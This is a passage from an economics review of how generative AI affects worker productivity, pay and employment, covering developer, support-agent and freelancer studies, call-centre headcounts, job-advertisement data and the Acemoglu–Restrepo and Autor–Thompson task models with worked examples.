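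Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on eight of them and cuts the other two to 12 minutes each, which saves 18% of her total working time. If she keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, it will show no saving.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

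The age of the code may matter as much as who works on it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by 12% at first and eventually by about half at the company's levels of AI use.

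The company's junior and senior developers gained about equally, but the gains were concentrated in code begun since 2022 and were close to zero in old code. METR's sixteen developers worked on mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines, so the age and size of the code may explain their slowdown better than their experience does. He and colleagues treat the company's gains as an upper bound because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Its developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

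### Cases where stronger performers gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom got a GPT-4 assistant that gave business advice. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. In the version later published in *Management Science*, the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by over 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

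Cruces and colleagues list more exceptions. Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that experienced developers got most of the gains, while those early in their careers showed little sign of benefiting. Roldan found that AI helped the more able participants more in a university debating competition. Studies of programmers have variously found larger gains for juniors, larger gains for experienced programmers, or no difference.

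| Work | AI and period | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more issues resolved an hour | Newer and weaker agents |
| After-sales support (Ni and colleagues) | Alibaba's Qwen models | Faster chats, better ratings, no fewer repeat contacts | Weaker agents; the top fifth got worse |
| Short professional writing (Noy and Zhang) | GPT-3.5, 2023 | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Weaker writers, in quality |
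| Developing a product (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023 | 25% faster, higher quality | Weaker consultants |
| Business problem chosen to defeat AI (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023 | Correct answers down from 84% to 60–71% | No gain |
| Replying to a business email (Cruces and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Scores up by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations | The less educated |
| Company software (Cui and colleagues) | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | Juniors and recent hires |
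| Company software (He and colleagues) | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | About 50% more pull requests | No clear difference by seniority |
| Mature open-source software (Becker and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 and 3.7, 2025 | 19% slower | Only experienced developers took part |
| Running a small business (Otis and colleagues) | GPT-4, by early 2024 | None detectable | Stronger owners |

### Why novices gain, and when they don't

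Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that AI passes on the habits of the best workers. The firm that built the support assistant trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Much of a good agent's skill, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a solution, is tacit, and the model could learn it from those conversations.

Several of their results fit this explanation. After the tool arrived, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the model to learn. Top agents gained almost nothing, since the tool mostly suggested versions of what they already did. Agents who followed the suggestions most closely gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least, but this is weaker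 evidence because agents chose how closely to follow them.

That does not explain why the quality of the best workers' work fell with the tool in both customer support studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suspect that the suggestions distracted these workers, or that they accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

The explanation also fits the writing experiments poorly, because GPT-3.5 was not trained on the best grant writers at a particular firm. It could write a competent press release, and weak writers handed that in instead of their own. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well regardless of their own effort, and an education gap reopened once they had to work without it. This looks like simplification, where AI lowers the skill a task requires and workers can benefit without picking up anyone's habits.

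AI simplifies a novice's work when its answer is usually better than the novice's own and the novice can use it unchanged. The Kenyan owners had to decide which advice suited their business, which the assistant could not do for them. The consultants had to notice that a fluent answer was wrong. METR's developers had knowledge of their projects that the model lacked. In these cases, AI either helped people who already had good judgement or helped nobody.

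Researchers mostly arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution. They also define a strong worker differently, by months in the job, a grade on an earlier task, schooling or how well a business is doing, and a worker who is strong on one measure may be weak on another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reach a similar view by sorting tasks into simple and complex ones. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four criteria: how much knowledge it takes, how unclear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

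Over 70% of the experiments that Cruces and colleagues reviewed use simple tasks. The finding that AI narrows gaps between workers is therefore well supported for short, well-defined tasks but much less so for whole jobs. Even where it holds, a novice who works faster can still lose their job if the employer now needs fewer novices. The pattern also may not last as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite an economic model by Benzell and Myers in which better AI can narrow inequality at one stage and widen it at another.

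### From faster tasks to finished products

Most of these experiments end when the worker hands in the task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further, from the first lines of code to the version that users can download. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI.

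Later tools had larger effects. Software that completes code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own took it to 180%. The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product:

| Output per developer, with all three kinds of tool | Multiple of the level without AI |
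|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release, and AI has sped up these steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort in the next. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

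A simple version with equal weights shows how strong a brake this is. Let $X$ be the code that reaches reviewers, $H$ their effort and $Y$ the finished output, all equal to 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If reviewers work as before, output rises by only 21% when AI doubles the code and by 26% when AI supplies unlimited code. Output can rise further only if reviewers work more or faster, or if AI takes over some of the reviewing.

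Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Since mid-2025 developers have launched more apps overall, but use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

These figures probably understate what some developers achieve. A release with twice as many features still counts as one release, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose whether to adopt AI, which could bias the comparison. Demirer and colleagues checked their method by running the same comparison for coding tools without AI, and the results supported it.

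At the company that He and colleagues studied, code review was the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the target, automated reviewers covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Reviewers are often more senior than the developers whose code they check, so AI saved developers time but added work for some of the most experienced staff.

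Code quality did not visibly suffer, as developers at the company reverted no larger a share of changes than before and did not have to fix more of them afterwards. Pull requests also got larger, and a larger share of them added features or fixed bugs, so the company did not reach its target just by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

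*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

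## How automating tasks changes pay and the number of jobs

When AI helps workers finish tasks faster, their pay may rise, or their employer may decide it needs fewer of them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) provides the standard model for working out which happens. In the model, production is a range of tasks, and firms give each task to whichever can do it more cheaply, workers or machines. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines.

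### Labour's share and output per worker

Average pay is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If each worker at a firm produces $100,000 a year and 60% of that goes to wages, average pay is $60,000.

Automation lowers the share of output that goes to workers, because machines do some of the work. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and with it the demand for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and labour's share is 60%, so average pay is $60,000. If automation cuts labour's share to 54%, output per worker must rise about 11%, to $111,111, for average pay to stay the same. If it rises by less, average pay falls even though each worker produces more.

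How much output grows depends on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. Imagine an economy with 100 tasks that each take 1% of spending, of which people do 60. AI then takes over six. If those six tasks cost $c$ times as much with people as with AI, and the economy's stock of capital stays the same, then roughly

$$\frac{\text{new pay}}{\text{old pay}} = \frac{54}{60}\times c^{0.06}.$$

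The fraction is the displacement effect and the power of $c$ is the productivity effect. Pay falls by about 10% if AI is 5% cheaper than people, and by 6% if it costs half as much. AI would have to do the six tasks at about a sixth of the cost for pay to hold steady.

Economists call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but saves little money. An example would be an automated phone line that costs nearly as much as the clerk it replaced. So in this model, AI that is barely good enough to replace people hurts pay more than AI that replaces them at a tiny fraction of the cost.

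The result depends on capital being scarce. Autor and Thompson note that if firms could get any amount of capital at a constant price, workers would eventually receive all the benefits of automation. Investors would keep adding machines until the return on them fell back to normal, and the rest of the gain would go into wages. For AI, capital includes data centres and power supplies, which take years to build, so workers could wait a long time for those wage gains.

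Acemoglu and Restrepo show that, unlike automation, creating tasks that people do better than machines always raises labour's share and the demand for labour. If new tasks brought labour's share back up from 54% to 57%, output per worker would have to grow by only about 5% to keep pay unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

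Autor and Thompson compared US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Routine tasks made up 65% of those that disappeared, while 76% of the new tasks were abstract, meaning they involved analysis or judgement. Occupations that gained more tasks than they lost saw pay and employment grow faster. That fits the model, but the changes took four decades, and nobody knows whether generative AI will create new tasks at the same pace. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations, so any forecast of the net number of jobs is incomplete.

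### When cheaper work creates more of it

The effect on a single occupation depends mainly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, $e$. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5% if $e$ is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if $e$ is 1.5.

Suppose AI cuts the hours needed per unit to a fraction $h$ of what they were, and the price falls in step. Sales then rise to $h^{-e}$ times their old level. Each sale takes $h$ times as many hours, so employment becomes

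$$h \times h^{-e} = h^{1-e}$$

times what it was. With $h = 0.8$, a 20% saving in hours, jobs fall by about 11% when $e$ is 0.5 and rise by about 12% when $e$ is 1.5. When $e$ is exactly 1, the extra sales just make up for the hours saved.

| Hours per unit after AI | $e = 0$ | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1$ | $e = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of before | −20% | −11% | 0 | +12% |
| 50% of before | −50% | −29% | 0 | +41% |
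| 20% of before | −80% | −55% | 0 | +124% |

In the invented town, each bookkeeper went from 10 clients to 16, so $h$ was 0.625. If prices fell in proportion to $h$, 100 bookkeepers would become 75 with a demand elasticity of about 0.4, and 110 with an elasticity of about 1.2.

The bottom row is less reliable than the top one because elasticities estimated from small price changes are a poor guide to what happens when AI does most of the work. A small business might commission a second logo if the price fell by a fifth, but it won't keep ordering more as the price approaches zero.

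The price may also fall by less than the hours worked. If wages make up only half of what a service costs, a 20% saving in hours lowers the price by just 10%. With $e$ at 1.5, employment falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%, and $e$ would have to exceed 2.1 for jobs to grow. If the firm keeps the entire saving as profit, sales don't change and a fifth of the jobs disappear.

When $e$ is below 1, customers spend less in total on the occupation's work and have money left for other things. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list this as one way technology can raise employment, because the extra spending supports jobs in other industries. Those jobs may be in a different town and need different skills, so a bookkeeper who has lost her job may not be able to take one.

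### Freelancers felt it first

Online freelancing is a good place to look for early effects because contracts are short, so clients can change what they buy within weeks, and because a job is often a single task. Employees do several tasks under contracts that are harder to change.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 workers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in less exposed occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the less exposed group. Freelancers who sold design and artwork had nearly the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney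 came out in 2022.

The average freelancer in the data started a job every two or three months and earned about $200 a month, so a 5.2% loss is only around $10 a month. But the losses were still growing when the data ended, according to *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article about the study. The estimates may also be too low, because Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023 and missed anyone who had already closed their account. However, they could not see work outside Upwork, so freelancers may have made up some of the lost income elsewhere.

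Contrary to the researchers' expectations, experienced, highly rated freelancers showed no sign of being safer and, if anything, lost more. Clients may have stopped paying extra for the best writers once cheaper ones could produce similar work with ChatGPT.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts instead of freelancers' earnings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators appeared. The Decoder reports that posts fell by about 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development, and that the data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023.

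Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining posts in the exposed categories were more complex and paid better, and that more freelancers were competing for each one. Hui and colleagues found that exposed freelancers earned less, which is compatible with better-paid posts. If clients stop posting the cheapest, simplest jobs, the average price of a post rises without anyone getting a raise.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by the skills they asked for. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the researchers then classified each group by what ChatGPT could do at its release. They called a group substitutable if someone without the skill could use AI to produce work of similar quality, and complementary if the work still needed an expert but AI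 could at least halve the expert's time. They counted the rest as unaffected.

Posts in the 12 substitutable groups fell by 25% relative to the unaffected ones. In absolute terms they fell by only 7%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere on the platform. The losses were mainly in jobs of up to three weeks. In the 59 complementary groups, posts showed no significant change overall, but this average hides large differences:

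| Type of freelance work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing for real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% |

New tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Building chatbots is a new task, for example, but few writers of "About us" pages can do it. Some freelancers did move from text work into programming, according to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), another study of an online marketplace.

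Teutloff and colleagues also found that posts asking for novices fell by about 15% in the complementary groups, while posts for more experienced freelancers hardly changed. They suggest that firms whose own junior staff work faster with AI have less need to hire novices from outside. In the substitutable groups, posts fell at every level of experience.

Studies have found different effects on demand for coding. Demirci and colleagues classed coding as easy to automate and found that demand fell by about a fifth. Teutloff and colleagues classed most programming as complementary to AI and found that demand for some kinds grew. The choice of comparison group matters more here than the classification. Teutloff and colleagues compared programming with work they treated as unaffected, including graphic design and illustration, because ChatGPT could not draw in 2022. But image generators were already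 reducing demand for those jobs, so the comparison probably makes the exposed skills look better off than they were.

Freelance writing also shows a limit of the elasticity formula, which assumes that the worker still produces every unit, only faster. A client who writes her own product descriptions with ChatGPT may well produce far more text than before without hiring a writer. Demand for writers can therefore collapse even when demand for text is highly elastic.

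All three sets of results date from 2023 or before, when the best available model was GPT-4 or something weaker. Evidence on freelancers since then is thinner. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Thirty interviews can't measure demand, but they show that freelancers who use AI often also see it replacing work like theirs.

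### Call centres, where the number of calls may be fixed

Call centres are a harder test because they employ people on ordinary contracts and AI has already measurably raised output there. If every agent in the world resolved 15% more issues an hour, as agents did in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's experiment, and the number of issues stayed the same, the industry would need 13% fewer agents.

The number of customer support issues may not grow much. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed, and estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. Callers usually pay nothing for support, so a cheaper agent gives them no reason to call more often. The company gets the saving, and could use it to shorten queues or to offer live help where it previously offered only a web page. It is unclear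 how much companies will do this, but $e$ is probably well below 1 for complaints about late parcels and perhaps higher for sales calls.

The global numbers look like those of an industry with limited demand. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-centre workers was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

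The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread, but those countries had already been sending this work abroad for years, so the timing alone doesn't prove much. The evidence from middle-income countries is more persuasive. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there moved in line with other office and administrative jobs. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. An ordinary recession would have hit both, so something specific to call centres probably changed.

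The industry's association in the Philippines says that the number of full-time staff rose by 4% in 2025, to 1.68 million (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president argued that this growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers.

But the industry could be growing in the Philippines while shrinking worldwide. Companies may be moving work there from countries where agents cost more, and AI may help them do it. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that call-centre data might now show the same effect on labour. If language matters less, employers can hire in more places. In the association's survey of executives, the top two sources of growth were additional work from existing clients and the arrival of new ones, with AI and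 automation third.

The Philippine count also includes finance, accounting and human resources work that firms do for clients abroad, so some of the growth may have come from outside call centres.

Growth there is slowing. The association forecasts that in 2026 staff will grow by 2.8%, to 1.73 million, and revenue by 5.3%. In 2025 revenue grew by 6.9%, and revenue per worker by about 3%. The industry's plan calls for 2.3 million workers by 2028, a third more than it expects to have at the end of 2026. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes the same pattern of rising revenue and slower hiring. The elasticity formula predicts this pattern for a country where demand still grows a little faster than output per worker.

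Jamaica's outsourcing industry has shrunk much faster, losing a third of its jobs in two years and leaving about 40,000. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the president of the industry's association attributed the losses to low productivity, a shortage of available workers and Hurricane Melissa (October 2025) rather than to AI. He has reasons to prefer causes that won't scare off clients, but a hurricane can reduce a call centre's staff, and global headcount figures include local shocks like this.

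The standard model does not cover what happens to workers after they leave their jobs, which matters as much for their welfare as the number of jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

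### Fewer exposed jobs, or the same jobs with different tasks

Employers can also respond to AI by changing the tasks in a job. Suppose half of all job advertisements are for bookkeepers, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for warehouse workers, with an exposure of 0.1. Average exposure is 0.35. It falls to 0.30 if employers cut bookkeepers to 40% of advertisements. It also falls to 0.30 if they keep bookkeepers at half of advertisements but remove enough exposed tasks, such as coding invoices, to lower a bookkeeper's exposure to 0.5. The same fall in average exposure can therefore come from fewer openings for bookkeepers or from a change in the work they do.

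*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* separates shifts in hiring between jobs from changes to the tasks within jobs, using US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Wang, Wei and Wang sampled 9.4 million advertisements and had a language model extract the tasks from each one and rate their exposure to generative AI, so two advertisements for the same occupation could differ in exposure. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, a shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together.

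For senior jobs, 71% of the decline in exposure to AI came from changes in which jobs employers advertised. For junior jobs, employers changed both the mix of openings and the tasks in them. Revelio Labs similarly found in its own data that much of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed roles, and the rest from employers dropping tasks from job descriptions.

If about two fifths of the adjustment happens within jobs, a count of bookkeeping vacancies would miss that share. A study that gives each occupation one fixed exposure score could miss it too.

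Neither part of the decomposition shows that AI caused the change. If banks and software firms hired less in 2023 because of high interest rates, average exposure would fall, and the method would count this as a shift in hiring away from exposed jobs. The wording of an advertisement can also change when the work has not. An employer might stop listing "prepare routine correspondence" because AI now does it, or because everyone takes it for granted.

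A study of one occupation gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that US vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering, where language models were less useful. Employers also asked for more experience, mainly by raising requirements within the same job titles rather than by shifting towards titles that had always required more.

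European data give a milder picture. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from a research institute in Luxembourg, covers more than 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg from 2018 to 2023. Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI increased, and employers asked more often for judgement and leadership alongside AI and data skills. Because the data cover all kinds of AI and end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, they provide little evidence about the tools European firms have bought since.

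### Identical workers and divisible jobs

The standard model gives clear answers partly because it assumes that a firm can assign tasks one at a time and divide them among workers however it likes. If AI takes over 40% of the hours in bookkeeping, a firm with ten bookkeepers keeps six and divides the remaining work among them. A builders' merchant with one bookkeeper can't cut 40% of its bookkeepers. It may keep her on full time and ask her to chase late payments as well, in which case the occupation loses no job and gains a task. Freelance markets come closest to the assumption because clients there buy one task at a time, which is one reason to be careful about applying the freelance results to employees.

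The model also assumes that everyone in an occupation has the same skills and the same pay. Under that assumption, a change in demand for an occupation should move its pay and its number of jobs in the same direction. But between 1980 and 2018, US bookkeepers became fewer and better paid, while stock clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Demand alone can't easily explain this, so the supply of people able to do the work must have changed too, and that depends on which tasks the computers took. But in the model's equation for pay, automating six tasks lowers labour's share by the same amount whether the tasks are copying figures into a ledger or spotting fraud.

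## Expert tasks and supporting tasks: why equal exposure can raise or lower pay

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson argue that bookkeepers and stock clerks fared differently because computers took over the bookkeepers' easier tasks and the stock clerks' harder ones. In their model, whether pay rises or falls depends on how much training the remaining tasks require.

### Who can do the remaining tasks

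Autor and Thompson rank all tasks on a single scale of expertise. They assume that workers can do any task up to their own level and none above it. An accountant can answer the telephone, but a receptionist can't prepare the year-end accounts. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, are at the bottom of the scale, and almost any adult can do them without training.

They also assume that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. A firm can't hire one person for the hard tasks and a lower-paid one for the rest, so every worker needs enough expertise for the hardest remaining task, even if it rarely comes up.

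In the formal version, a worker's expertise is a number between 0 and 1, with equal numbers of workers at every level. Each occupation consists of some generic tasks and all the expert tasks from 0 up to its hardest, $\varphi$. Machines can do every expert task up to a level $I$, which rises as technology improves. The share of the occupation's tasks that machines do is then

$$\frac{\min(\varphi, I)}{\varphi + \theta(1-\varphi)},$$

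where $\theta$ sets how many generic tasks there are. Autor and Thompson use 1.5 in their illustrations.

Take two occupations whose hardest tasks are at 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose machines learn to do everything up to 0.6:

| | Hardest task at 0.6 | Hardest task at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do | 50% | 55% |
| Workers able to do the job before | 40% | 20% |
| Workers able to do the job now | 100% | 20% |
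| Pay | Drops to that of unskilled jobs | Rises |
| Employment | Jumps | Stays the same |

Machines do about half the work in both occupations. In the harder occupation, they do the easier tasks cheaply. Each worker then produces more and no new competitors can enter, so pay rises. In the easier occupation, machines leave only generic tasks, so people move in from unskilled jobs until the pay is no better than elsewhere, which helps the newcomers but hurts existing workers. In this model, automation always raises total output but always leaves someone worse off.

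The model's prediction about employment is weaker for an occupation that loses its easy tasks. Automating those tasks disqualifies nobody, because everyone in the occupation could already do its hardest one. Employment there falls only relative to occupations that more people can now enter. Autor and Thompson also argue, less formally, that such a job becomes more specialised, so fewer people qualify for it. That argument requires something the formal model leaves out, such as trainees who mostly did the easy tasks while they learned the hard ones.

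### Bookkeepers and stock clerks again

Stock clerks used to check goods against specifications, compile inventories and work out prices. These tasks took some training, but computers took over much of the work, leaving the clerks mostly to count, weigh and shelve goods. Bookkeepers recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Computers took over much of that too, but bookkeepers still had to solve problems and make decisions that needed specialised knowledge.

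| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980 the stock clerks earned 9% more than the bookkeepers. By 2018 the bookkeepers earned 46% more than the stock clerks.

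Autor and Thompson concede that the number of bookkeepers could plausibly have fallen for another reason. Computers may have made each one so productive that fewer were needed to do all the bookkeeping customers wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that the price elasticity of demand for every occupation's work is above 1.

Pay data help distinguish between these explanations. Weaker demand alone would have held back bookkeepers' pay, but their pay rose by 39% while average US pay rose by roughly a quarter. Some of that rise may only reflect low-paid workers leaving, as in the invented town. Autor and Thompson's analysis suggests that both the mix of workers and the pay of those already in an occupation changed, but they could not separate the two effects with confidence.

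Weaker demand also seems to have played some part. Bookkeepers' pay rose about 10% relative to the average worker's, and their jobs fell by 31%. If higher pay were the only cause, employers would have cut about 4% of jobs for each 1% rise in relative pay, which would be an unusually strong reaction.

Stock clerks are better evidence for the model, because a shift in demand alone could not have nearly tripled their number while lowering their pay. Computers may have opened the occupation to more people, but two occupations aren't enough to show that this was the main reason.

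### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the idea on the whole US economy, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task requires by the rarity of the words in its official description. They reasoned that people use a specialised word when it saves a long explanation and they expect to be understood. Two economists who meet at a conference use jargon at once, but on a plane they speak plainly until they discover that they share a profession. Government job descriptions are written for job-seekers and mostly avoid jargon, so a word like "conduit" in an electrician's tasks is probably there because it was hard to replace.

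Autor and Thompson measure expertise using a guide to how often words appear in American school and college texts. The guide gives each word a score of $10 \times (\log_{10} U + 4)$, where $U$ is the number of times the word occurs per million words, reduced if the word appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" scores 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the score from 100 so that rarer words count as more expert, then average the results over the words in each task and over the tasks in each occupation. Some simple words, such as "mop", are rare in print, so they adjust the scores using a list of 3,000 words that most children know by the fourth grade.

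The measure predicts pay fairly well. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. Among occupations with the same share of graduates, the differences were 15% and 19%.

But the measure produces some strange errors. Dental assistants score 2.1 standard deviations above the average and computer scientists 1.3, although computer scientists earn more than twice as much. The task of putting inspection stickers on cars scores 2.4. Executives score too low because their official task descriptions are vague, such as "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson expect these errors to matter less when comparing the same occupation over time, since errors that stay the same cancel out.

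The measure also averages the expertise levels of an occupation's tasks, whereas in the model the hardest task determines who can enter, and this difference could matter more. Suppose an occupation has three tasks, at levels 1, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and a machine takes over the one at 6. The average falls from 5 to 4.5, which would appear in the data as a loss of expertise, but the job still requires someone who can work at level 8. Later researchers have extended the model with an index of how hard an occupation is to enter.

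### What changed in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compare job descriptions from the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O*NET from 2018. The two sources almost never describe a task in the same words, so they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar meanings giving similar lists. They chose the cut-off for a match by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. A 1977 task with no match in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 counts as added. For file clerks, for example, operating a keypunch was removed and entering data into computer systems was added.

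They then estimated, for 303 occupations covering US civilian employment,

$$\Delta \ln w_j = \alpha + \beta_1 \Delta E_j + \beta_2 \Delta N_j + \gamma_{g(j)} + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\Delta \ln w_j$ is the growth of average hourly pay in occupation $j$ between 1980 and 2018, $\Delta E_j$ the change in the average expertise of its tasks and $\Delta N_j$ the percentage change in their number, all per decade. The term $\gamma_{g(j)}$ allows for differences between twelve broad groups of occupations. A second equation replaces pay with employment.

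| Change over a decade | Effect on pay | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise up by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks up by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

More expertise goes with higher pay and fewer jobs, as the model predicts, while more tasks go with higher pay and more jobs. All four estimates are statistically significant.

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by supply and demand. When an occupation loses tasks, employers need fewer workers and pay them less. When an occupation comes to require less expertise, more people can do it, so employment rises while pay falls.

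Automation usually changes both the number of tasks in an occupation and the expertise the remaining tasks require. When it removes easy tasks, as it did for bookkeepers, the loss of tasks and the rise in expertise both reduce the number of jobs. The loss of tasks lowers pay while the rise in expertise raises it, so pay can go up or down. When automation removes expert tasks, as it did for stock clerks, the loss of tasks and the fall in expertise both lower pay. The loss of tasks reduces the number of jobs while the fall in expertise increases it, so the number of jobs can go up or down.

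The estimates imply that an occupation that loses 10% of its tasks in a decade needs its average expertise to rise by roughly 0.19 standard deviations for its pay to keep up with other occupations. In that case, its employment would fall by about a fifth. Probably few occupations saw a rise in expertise that large. In clerical work, the broad group where expertise grew fastest, the average rise was about 0.03 standard deviations a decade.

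This calculation assumes that adding and removing tasks have equal and opposite effects. When Autor and Thompson estimated the two effects separately, the estimated fall in pay from removing tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between expertise and pay held for both removed and added tasks. The evidence on employment comes mostly from removed tasks.

On its own, the change in expertise also explains only about 3.5% of the variation in occupations' pay growth over these decades and 2% of the variation in their employment growth. Trade or changes in customers' tastes could matter more to a particular occupation.

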